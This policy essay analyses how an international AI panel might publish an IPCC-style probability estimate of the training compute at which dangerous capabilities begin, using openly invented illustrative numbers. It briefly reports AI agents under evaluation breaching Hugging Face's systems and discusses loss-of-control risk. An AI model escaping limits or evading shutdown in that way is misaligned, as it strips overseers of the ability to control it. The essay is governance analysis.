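# Producing an internationally agreed estimate of where dangerous AI capabilities begin

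## What would be estimated, and which bodies could estimate it

An international cap on AI training is a proposed agreement under which governments would limit how much computation any developer may use to train a single AI model. The rationale is that models gain abilities as developers train them with more computation, and that some of those abilities could enable severe harm. A sensible limit depends on where the dangerous abilities begin, which nobody knows. Climate negotiators have faced similar uncertainty for decades. They rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that states many of its findings as ranges, each with an agreed probability. A scientific panel on AI might do the same for the point where dangerous abilities begin. Whether it could, and how governments with different tolerances for risk would treat its estimate while bargaining over a cap,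 depends first on what exactly the panel would estimate.

### Training compute and dangerous capabilities

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. *Training compute* is the total number of these arithmetic operations, not their rate, and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform a little under 10^26 operations in 100 days if they ran at full speed the whole time, which chips in real training runs never do. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one *order of magnitude*, so 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times 10^24. A *compute cap* is an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any one model.

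Compute appeals to people who want a cap because a developer can count it before training starts, and because large amounts of it require large amounts of hardware, which is concentrated in a few places. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body discussed below, cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a cap would bind those two countries long before any others.

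Compute is a rougher gauge of what a model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that extra computation in initial training still improves models, but that a growing share of the gains comes from techniques developers apply afterwards. One of those techniques lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, and that computation is not counted in the training total.

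A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or escape from human control. The term needs a more precise definition before anyone can estimate a numerical threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The threshold may be at a level of compute that developers have already passed if "help" is defined loosely, or well above current levels if it means that a novice succeeds with the model and fails without it.

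A threshold for loss of control is harder to estimate. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up the subject in September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), the panel counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that people could lose control of a system if its goal conflicts with what they want, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment leaves it free to do so. Training compute most directly affects the capability. The goal depends on how developers train the model, and the environment on where they let it run,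 so two companies could use the same 10^27 FLOP and end up with systems that differ greatly in danger. A compute cap counts only the compute used to train the model, whereas the panel holds that evaluators should examine the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone.

The estimate can still be meaningful, but whoever asks for it has to write down the capability, the test for it and the setting. If a panel skipped this step, its experts would answer different questions in the same units.

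### Onset compute and an invented example

*Onset compute*, written D, is the smallest amount of training compute at which a stated dangerous capability appears, given the methods available at a stated date. Each capability has its own D, and a cap meant to guard against several of them must be below the smallest D. The date matters because new methods can raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. If researchers find methods that need a tenth of the compute for the same result, D falls by a factor of ten, and a cap that was safe last year may no longer be safe.

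Since nobody knows D, an honest answer gives probabilities. Write F(c) for the probability that D is at or below c:

F(c) = P(D ≤ c)

If governments set the cap at c, F(c) is the probability that a developer could stay within the cap and still build a model with the dangerous capability. It is not the probability of a catastrophe, since a model may have a capability that nobody misuses. F does not have to reach 1. An expert who is unsure whether any amount of training would produce the capability can let the curve level off at, say, 0.7.

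The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how such an estimate works. Suppose a panel agreed that the base-10 logarithm of D follows a normal distribution with mean 28 and standard deviation 1.5. The median onset would then be 10^28 FLOP, and one standard deviation would be one and a half orders of magnitude. The example uses the logarithm because experts in this area tend to be wrong by factors (ten times too high, a hundred times too low) rather than by fixed amounts.

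To find the compute at which the probability reaches p, take the standard normal quantile z for p and compute 10^(28 + 1.5z):

| Probability that D is at or below c | z | c, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.33 | 10^24.5 |
| 5% | −1.64 | 10^25.5 |
| 17% | −0.95 | 10^26.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 10^28 |
| 83% | 0.95 | 10^29.4 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 10^30.5 |

The range from the 17th to the 83rd percentile holds 66% of the probability, enough for the IPCC's term "likely", and its upper end is about 730 times its lower end. For the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the ratio is roughly 86,000.

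Two governments could both accept this estimate and still choose very different caps. One might tolerate a 17% chance that its cap already permits dangerous capabilities, perhaps because it expects large benefits from more capable AI, while the other might tolerate only 1%. On the same curve, the first government's cap would be 10^26.6 and the second's 10^24.5. Before rounding, the exponents differ by 2.06, so the caps differ by a factor of about 115. On the ten thousand chips from the earlier example, the first cap would allow a training run of about fourteen months, and the second would allow less than four days.

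So agreement on the science can leave the parties two orders of magnitude apart. The size of the gap has a simple source, though. Divide one cap by the other and the median cancels, which leaves

ratio of the caps = 10^(1.5 × (z₁ − z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ belong to the two tolerances. Move the median to 10^26 or 10^30 and both governments shift their caps by the same factor, still about 115 apart. Halve the standard deviation to 0.75 and the ratio drops to about 11. Better evidence about where the middle lies tells both governments how strict to be, but only a narrower curve brings them closer to each other.

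### A report that answers to its chair

Two international bodies already assess AI risks for governments, and either might be asked to estimate such a curve. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until participating countries settle on a long-term international home.

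More than 30 people, led by the chair, write the report, and an Expert Advisory Panel reviews the drafts. Bengio and colleagues report that 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one representative to the panel for the 2026 edition. The nations include China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

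The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for handling disagreement among the first report's advisers. The chair and secretariat work towards consensus, and if that fails, the chair decides. Advisers who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules were meant to be reviewed before later editions, but the 2026 report keeps their central feature, a chair and writers who can publish without anyone else's consent.

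This is an advantage for an estimate of onset compute, because a range that most of the evidence supported could still be published on time and in plain figures even if five advisers disliked it. The drawback is that no government would have committed itself to the range. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and a delegation that found the range inconvenient could quote that statement.

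### Forty people and a broad consensus

The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives the term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The panel must give the General Assembly one report a year and may add thematic briefs. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that the same resolution set up.

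Governments have less control over this panel than over the IPCC, whose summaries they approve line by line. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the bloc wanted a loose channel for governments to give administrative guidance, and that the countries of the Global North fiercely opposed it. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, which left the panel without rules of procedure. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to both write and administer the rules, according to the article.

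The panel has so far used an informal rule of agreement. It presented its preliminary report, published in July 2026, as the product of a "broad consensus", and added that no member need endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told a United Nations press conference that forty scientists from different contexts build towards the centre rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as "the minimum we all agree on".

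Building towards the centre of opinion is reasonable for a general assessment, but it could go wrong for onset compute, because a cautious government sets its cap from the far low end of the distribution and has little use for the centre. Suppose two panel members both put the median at 10^28, one with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude and the other with a standard deviation of 2. They would agree on the same headline estimate, but their 1% points would be 10^25.7 and 10^23.3, more than 200 times apart. A panel seeking consensus would find the median easiest to agree on and the low tail hardest, and might well leave the tail out.

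The two bodies also have people in common. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. If both bodies published similar ranges, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies.

A low estimate could cost AI companies a great deal of money, and four of the UN panel's forty members hold primary positions at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Members have to disclose conflicts of interest. A Tech Policy Press article, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argues for publishing each member's disclosures, as the European Medicines Agency does. The case for publishing them gets stronger if the panel's estimate is used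 to decide who may train which AI models.

### Where the mandates stop

Neither body may tell governments what to do. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and the General Assembly asked the UN panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the July press conference, Bengio defended keeping evidence separate from recommendations. He said that truth and preferences are different kinds of things and that mixing them distorts the truth, and he gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

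Onset compute splits fairly well along that line. A panel could publish the curve F, which is a claim about the world, and leave governments to choose the tolerance, such as 1% or 17%, which is a preference. The panel would then not be prescribing anything. The split is imperfect because deciding which capabilities count as dangerous, and how much help to a would-be attacker counts as "substantial", depends partly on values. Governments could make those decisions in advance and give the panel a definition.

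The harder limit on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that the General Assembly's resolution confines its activities to "the non-military domain". The panel takes this to exclude military applications of AI and lethal autonomous weapons, and also the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to the extent that such use concerns the military domain.

The remaining biological concern is misuse by non-State actors. The panel finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but it lists the actual extent of the risk among the matters on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

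This exclusion fits badly with a compute cap because it separates soldiers from private persons, while onset compute is a property of the model, whoever uses it. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can do so for any user. The panel could probably estimate the onset of help to a lone novice within its mandate. On its own reading of that mandate, it could not estimate the onset of help to a state weapons programme, where the users are already experts and need something different from the model. Governments negotiating a cap with a rival would care about the estimate for state programmes at least as much. The *International AI Safety Report* has no such exclusion in its statement of scope, and it covers biological and chemical risks as well as loss of control, so a government that wanted both estimates from one body would have to ask there.

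The UN panel's mandate had not changed by early December 2026. When the panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, the United Nations again described its remit as non-military and non-prescriptive. In that brief, the panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A later brief covered what countries need to benefit from AI, a subject that has little to do with onset compute. The UN Innovation Network summarised that brief on 20 November in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

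The next opportunities to seek an estimate come in 2027. The United Nations (2026) has announced the panel's first comprehensive report for that year, and the UN General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, during a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the panel grew. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Governments could therefore ask it for an estimate of onset compute, and could widen its mandate if they also wanted the military half. However, the panel's task under the resolution would still be to synthesise and analyse existing research, and if no one has published estimates of D, there is little to synthesise. The panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, so it could try asking specialists for their own probabilities and pooling the answers.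 It is unclear from the resolution whether that would count as synthesis.

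## The case for likelihood ranges in the manner of the IPCC

Every government negotiating a cap will act on some belief about where onset compute lies, even if the panel offers no estimate. If the panel writes only that dangerous capabilities "may emerge" as training compute grows, each delegation can interpret the sentence to suit itself, and nobody can later show that any of them misread it. A range with a probability attached gives them all the same claim to accept or dispute. Supporters of such ranges can accept that the evidence is poor and still argue that one stated guess, with its uncertainty shown, serves negotiators better than several unstated ones.

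People tend to assume that others understand a probability word as they do, but even government agencies define these words differently. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the probability terms of the US National Intelligence Council with those of Britain's Defence Intelligence and found that the two lists differed on every phrase. On the example distribution, a training run of 10^27 FLOP has a 25% chance of reaching onset. An American analyst following the US list would call that "unlikely" (20–45%), and a British analyst following the UK list would call it a "realistic possibility" (25–50%). These two countries are close allies that share a language, whereas a cap would need the agreement of the United States and China.

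Numerical likelihoods also let people check the panel's accuracy. Ho and colleagues observe that lawyers explain "reasonable doubt" with more vague words, partly because a figure such as 90% would make errors of judgement easier to expose. Exposing errors is useful when a panel's estimate might decide who may train which models. If the panel gave 66% ranges for twenty capabilities and its experts judged their own uncertainty well, about thirteen of the ranges should turn out to contain the onset. If only five did, governments would know to distrust the next set. The check would work less well once a cap was in force, because nobody could lawfully train the larger models needed to detect a high onset. It would still catch the more dangerous error, where a capability appears below its range.

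### Recording disagreement

The remaining argument for likelihood ranges is that they can show where experts disagree. Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has bodies that gather evidence but none that forms a scientific consensus from it. He proposed that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, do this, with the IPCC as its model. According to Bommasani, when IPCC authors cannot agree, they use calibrated terms that show the disagreement "without forcing artificial consensus".

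A range can do this for onset compute. A panel might split evenly into two camps, one with a median of 10^27 FLOP and the other with a median of 10^29, each with a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude. Averaging the two curves gives a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in log10 FLOP, almost exactly the example distribution, without either camp changing its estimate. The width of the pooled curve reflects both the uncertainty within each camp and the disagreement between them.

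Pooling also hides how far apart the two camps are. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the first camp gives a 19% chance of reaching onset and the second gives 0.4%. The pooled figure, a little over 9%, matches neither camp's view. A panel that wanted the benefit of a single range without hiding this disagreement would have to print the two camps' curves next to it.

Bommasani names the design of regulatory thresholds as a topic on which researchers lack consensus. The best-known example is the Biden administration's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Some researchers think compute thresholds are a good idea if governments run them well, others think compute is too poor a proxy for risk, and a third group would use it only in combination with measures closer to the harm. Bommasani's suggested pilots include a standing working group, a public debate on an unsettled question, and surveys of researchers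 before and after the conference. Bommasani does not ask anyone to estimate onset compute, but such surveys could collect probabilities of onset as easily as opinions.

One objection is that AI researchers are too divided for this approach. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only after sustained effort, and that people who disagree about a quantity can still agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. The first reply is weaker because climate scientists were studying a physical system whose workings did not change in the meantime, whereas new training methods can lower onset compute between one survey and the next. The second is stronger because two camps whose median estimates differ 100-fold could still agree on which test results would prove one of them wrong.

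In 2024, AI safety researchers discussed the more modest idea of adopting the IPCC's vocabulary and leaving the institutions alone. The vocabulary is appealing because climate scientists have used it for decades in a bitterly contested field and have revised the terms that confused people. However, the IPCC's scale stops at 1% and 99%, and people who worry about catastrophe may care about the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand. One suggested remedy was to print the probability in brackets after the word each time, which psychologists had already tested on climate reports.

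### From evidence to a likelihood

The IPCC took about two decades to reach its present system. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly volume on the IPCC, only the physical scientists used formal uncertainty language in the first assessment report. The IPCC first tried a common standard in the third report, and authors adapted it chapter by chapter. For the fourth, each of the three working groups could choose its own approach. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended that all three groups use one scale. The IPCC produced new guidance that year and used it for the fifth and sixth reports.

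The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises author teams to settle early, before they have any findings to grade, which questions call for a collective view and which for a range of views. It also suggests that members might each write down a private estimate before discussing it, because groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. If forty panel members estimating onset compute hear a co-chair's median first, the spread of their estimates will probably reflect deference as much as uncertainty.

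Next, IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they derive a confidence level on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement should raise confidence, but there is no fixed formula and authors have some latitude. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only those two ratings. They should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain their reasons. The confidence level rates the grounds for a finding, not its probability. IPCC authors record disagreement mainly through this level, although Bommasani attributes that role to the likelihood terms.

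Only then does likelihood come in, and only if the evidence allows. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases by how much the authors know about a variable:

- If nobody understands or can measure the underlying process, the authors give the grades for evidence and agreement and no more.
- If they know the direction of an effect, they add a confidence level where possible.
- The same applies if they know the order of magnitude.
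- If they can give a range, "based on quantitative analysis or expert judgment", they attach a likelihood to it where possible.
- If they can give a probability for an event or a range of outcomes, they state it, and their confidence should be high or very high.
- If they can give a whole probability distribution, they publish it or its percentiles, again with high or very high confidence.

Throughout the assessment, IPCC authors keep what the guidance calls a traceable account, a passage in the underlying chapter that describes the evidence, the standards they applied to it, the assumptions they made and how they reconciled conflicting results. A delegate who doubts a sentence in the summary can use this account to check the evidence and reasoning behind it.

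The table below lists the likelihood terms, including three that the IPCC uses less often ("extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely"). The last column uses the example distribution to show the amounts of training compute c for which a panel could apply each term to the statement "onset compute is at or below c".

| Term | Probability | c on the example distribution, in FLOP |
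|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 10^31.5 and above |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | 10^30.5 and above |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 10^29.9 and above |
| Likely | 66–100% | 10^28.6 and above |
| More likely than not | more than 50% | above 10^28 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 10^27.3 to 10^28.6 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | up to 10^27.3 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | up to 10^26.1 |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | up to 10^25.5 |
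| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | up to 10^24.5 |

The categories overlap, so an outcome with a 4% probability is unlikely, very unlikely and extremely unlikely, and a careful author picks the narrowest term that fits. Authors may use "about as likely as not" only for outcomes with a middling probability, not for those whose probability they don't know.

An AI panel could use the last of the six cases in the IPCC guidance. That case allows a probability distribution to be derived from "a formal quantitative survey of expert views", and nothing in the guidance requires a physical model. So a panel with no established theory of how much compute it takes for dangerous capabilities to begin could ask specialists for their probabilities, pool them, explain the method and publish the percentiles.

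The requirement of high confidence is a problem for a panel that relies on a survey. A good survey can establish with high confidence what experts believe about onset compute, but that does not justify high confidence in where onset lies, which is what the guidance requires. The guidance's provision for a range based on expert judgement suits a panel better. It allows a likelihood "when possible" and sets no minimum for confidence, so a panel could publish a range, call it likely, mark it "low confidence" and explain that it did so because the matter is of major concern. The panel could not do this if it rated its evidence as limited and its agreement as low, and a sceptic could fairly say that both ratings fit onset compute. The best available reply is that agreement depends on the claim. Experts whose medians differ 100-fold may well agree that onset below 10^24 FLOP is improbable, and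 a panel could begin with such claims.

### What the panel would write

If the panel adopted the example distribution, its summary might contain statements like these (the capability, the test, the date and the confidence levels are as invented as the numbers):

- With the methods available on 1 January 2027, the onset compute for substantial help to a novice with a biological weapon, as measured by the test in Annex A, is *likely* (66%) between 10^26.6 and 10^29.4 FLOP (*low confidence*).
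- It is *very likely* (90%) between 10^25.5 and 10^30.5 FLOP (*low confidence*).
- A training run of 10^27 FLOP is *unlikely* (25%) to reach onset (*low confidence*).
- A training run of 10^26 FLOP is *very unlikely* (9%) to reach onset (*low confidence*).
- A training run of 10^24.5 FLOP is *exceptionally unlikely* (1%) to reach onset (*medium confidence*).

The definitions rightly take up more room than the finding in the first sentence. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) warns that readers may disagree about a statement because they read the probability word differently or because they picture a different event. In its example, the IPCC finds that a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current is very unlikely, and people can dispute "large" and "abrupt" as well as "very unlikely". "Substantial help"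 is even more open to dispute than "large" or "abrupt" unless the annex defines it.

The statement about 10^26 FLOP shows a weakness of the scale. Calling a 9% chance "very unlikely" is correct by the IPCC's definitions, but it sounds like an all-clear. The government in the earlier example that tolerates a 1% chance would find the run nine times too risky, and few people would board an aircraft with a 9% chance of crashing because the airline called a crash very unlikely. The term is also coarse. It covers every run between the 1% and 10% points of the example distribution, where a cautious government would be choosing its cap, even though training compute grows by a factor of about 37 over that range.

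The IPCC's own guidance addresses most of these problems. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a numerical range to verbal terms when there is enough information. They encourage authors to report the tails of the distribution, because improbable outcomes can matter most when the damage is large or irreversible. They also suggest stating both sides of a probability, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. A panel following this guidance would report the 1% and 5% points of its curve next to the likely range, and state that a run of 10^26 FLOP has a 91% chance of staying below onset and a 9% chance of reaching it.

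A panel that sought consensus might still leave out the tail. Critics have accused the IPCC of playing down extreme outcomes for that reason, as Bommasani acknowledges. According to the chapter *Uncertainty*, for example, the fourth assessment report left out the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets and merely noted the exclusion. The guidance for the report after that encourages reporting tails.

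### How people read the terms

In their experiment, Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read thirteen sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought it was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also click to open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range inside every sentence. One was shown the IPCC's full range for the term, and the other a narrower range.

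The volunteers read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, below the IPCC's floor of 90%, and the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, above its ceiling of 10%. When the sentences included numbers, the medians moved to 90% and 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53% to 41%. Access to the table helped only slightly. Volunteers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges, so a panel that prints "8–10%" can expect readers to infer a narrower range than they would from "0–10%".

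Readers who interpreted statements about onset compute in this way would overestimate the danger rather than take false comfort. They would take "very unlikely to reach onset" to mean a chance of about a third, compared with the 9% on the curve. If the panel instead wrote that the run was "very likely to stay below onset", the same readers would infer a chance of about 14% of reaching it. The panel's choice of phrase could more than double the apparent danger without changing the estimate.

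*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an international survey with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, respondents interpreted the IPCC's likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people overall interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when they were given the numbers. Putting the numbers in the text also made interpretations more similar across languages, which countries need when they negotiate a shared estimate.

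For a cap, the comparison with China matters most. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) gave the IPCC's terms to psychology students in London and Shandong, and then to people in Hyde Park and in a park in Jinan. In both Chinese samples the median reading of "likely" was 50%, against the IPCC's minimum of 66%. The study also found that the Chinese version of the 2007 report had translated "unlikely" with a term that means "impossible", and about half of the Chinese students read it as a probability of zero. The same mistranslation in a report on onset compute would have meant telling the Chinese government that a run with a 25% chance of reaching onset could not reach it.

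Even the smaller discrepancy could change a cap substantially. Suppose the panel writes that onset is "likely" between 10^26.6 and 10^29.4 FLOP and gives no percentage. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 66% would infer a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and put the 1% point at 10^24.5 FLOP. A reader who takes it to mean 50% would infer a broader curve, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and put the 1% point at 10^23.1 FLOP. Two governments with the same tolerance of 1% would then propose caps about 28 times apart if they interpreted "likely" in these two ways.

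Printing the number is simpler than redefining the words to match how people use them. When Ho and colleagues derived new boundaries from American readers' answers and tested them on British and Australian readers, the share of readings inside the boundaries rose from about a quarter to 40% or more. By one of their two methods, "likely" would cover 40–75%. But a new AI panel with its own meaning for "likely" would add another set of definitions to the several that already conflict, and the Chinese readings suggest that boundaries fitted to Americans would not suit readers everywhere. Since most people in the multinational survey still missed the IPCC's meaning even when shown the numbers, it would be sensible to use only the figure in any clause that sets a cap.

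Some IPCC authors doubt that any of this affects governments. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, as saying that policymakers from 195 countries understood the terms and that none raised a serious objection. He has a point, because delegates, unlike campus volunteers, bring scientific advisers. However, the lack of objections doesn't show that the delegates understood the terms, since people who misread a word without realising it have no reason to object.

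The experts do not do especially well themselves. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed contributors to the IPCC's sixth round of reports and asked them what probability range they associated with four combinations of terms. These are the shares of answers that fell within the IPCC's definitions:

| Combination | Answers within the IPCC's definition |
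|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Many of the 346 people who opened the survey skipped questions, so the figures are rough. The drop from high to medium confidence is large all the same. When the researchers lowered the confidence level, the experts gave wider ranges and shifted them towards 50%, although by the official definition "likely" means at least 66% whatever the confidence. Familiarity with the guidance was uneven too: 81% of the physical scientists said they followed it always or very frequently, against 50% of the engineers, the group whose training is perhaps closest to that of AI researchers. (A programming error removed the case that covers formal expert surveys from one of the questions, so the study cannot show how often authors use the option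 an AI panel would need.)

IPCC authors have also used the framework unevenly. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied it inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Some authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable. An AI panel that borrowed the system would have to decide how to interpret the two together, because confidence in estimates of onset compute will usually be low.

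### What to do with "likely, low confidence"

An example with two coins, which Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's *Climate Change Assessments* adapts from the philosopher Karl Popper, illustrates the difference between a probability and the grounds for it. You know nothing about the first coin, but you have seen the second land heads in about half of a thousand tosses. You might say the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but you have much better grounds for saying so about the second. Disagreement can weaken the grounds in a similar way. If half of a group of coin experts is sure of heads and the other half is sure of tails, their average is 50%, the same as for a group whose members all say 50%. Most people would trust the second group's figure more.

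On this view, confidence applies to the probability statement, not to the event. The three philosophers use this to explain findings that otherwise seem to conflict. A panel can raise its confidence without new research by widening the probability range, or narrow the range by accepting lower confidence. It might therefore write that a run of 10^26 FLOP is "very unlikely (0–10%) to reach onset, low confidence" and also "unlikely (0–33%) to reach onset, high confidence". The two statements are consistent, and a government can learn from them that the panel's best estimate is below one in ten and that the panel would be surprised if the right figure were above one in three.

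Formally, each confidence level corresponds to a set of probability curves, and the set for a higher level contains the sets for lower levels. For onset compute, the low-confidence set might contain only the example distribution, and the high-confidence set every normal curve with a median between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP and a standard deviation between 1 and 2 orders of magnitude. Across the high-confidence set, the probability that a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches onset varies from 0.1% to 31%, all of which falls within "unlikely".

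*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* contends that the IPCC cannot implement the proposed model coherently and that adopting it could mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that the objection to trading confidence against precision comes from overzealous Bayesianism, the insistence that a rational person always has one exact probability. They add that IPCC authors used a version of the disputed procedure in the sixth assessment report. The model looks easier to apply for a small panel with one main quantity to estimate than for the IPCC, whose authors grade thousands of findings in many fields.

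A Bayesian government would mostly ignore the confidence level when it set the cap. It would use the 9% figure as it stands, though it might still ask how soon better evidence could change it. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who supports this approach and says that policymakers who lack firm probabilities should do their best with the ones they have and stick with expected value. They disagree, arguing that a government may reasonably refuse to base a high-stakes decision on guesses that only look precise.

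A government that refuses needs another rule. The most cautious rule that Bradley and colleagues discuss judges each option by its worst expected result across the whole set of curves. Under this rule, a government with a fixed risk tolerance would require the risk to stay within it even on the least favourable curve. With a tolerance of 17% and the high-confidence set, the cap falls from 10^26.6 to 10^25.1 FLOP, a factor of 30. With a tolerance of 1%, it falls to about 10^22.3 FLOP, which the ten thousand chips from the earlier example would use up in under forty minutes. Bradley and colleagues consider the rule too cautious for general use, and this example supports their view. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best results. If a government weights them equally, the chance that a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches onset is about 15.5%, which is within the 17% tolerance.

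How much confidence to require should depend on the decision, as it does in the decision models that Bradley and colleagues favour. This gives "likely, low confidence" a practical meaning. A low-confidence estimate is good enough for deciding whether developers must report runs above 10^26 FLOP, because a mistake would only mean some paperwork. A government deciding whether to permit runs that might produce a model nobody can recall has reason to ask the panel for a wider range held with high confidence, and to set the cap from that. It should not quietly shift the probability towards 50% because the confidence is low, as the surveyed IPCC authors did. The panel has already reported the weakness of the evidence, so the shift would count it twice.

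This does give governments one more thing to disagree about. Two of them could accept the same curves and the same 17% tolerance and still propose caps that differ by a factor of 30, because one insists on high confidence and the other does not. The panel cannot settle that for them, just as it cannot choose their risk tolerance. Reluctant delegations also get another label to contest, and delegations have already used the IPCC's calibrated language to slow approval of its summaries.

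## The case that the evidence supports only scenarios and recorded disagreement

Some researchers think a panel should not publish a likelihood range for onset compute, even one marked "low confidence." They argue that nobody knows enough to say how likely any range of values is, so publishing one would present guesses as findings. They think the panel should instead describe several ways AI might develop, and record where experts disagree and why.

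### What the two panels publish now

The two existing panels already work roughly like this. For the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues developed four scenarios for 2030 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
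| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle longer tasks on a computer but do not reliably learn new skills | Antibiotics, where discovery slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that finish many professional tasks a person might need a month for | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

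They call all four plausible, give none of them a probability, and find little expert consensus on which is most likely. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that improvement had not slowed and was possibly speeding up. That makes a stall look less likely, but a list without probabilities cannot show the change. The UN panel also describes future developments in the short, medium and long term, from larger models and early agents to self-improving agents, but gives no dates or probabilities.

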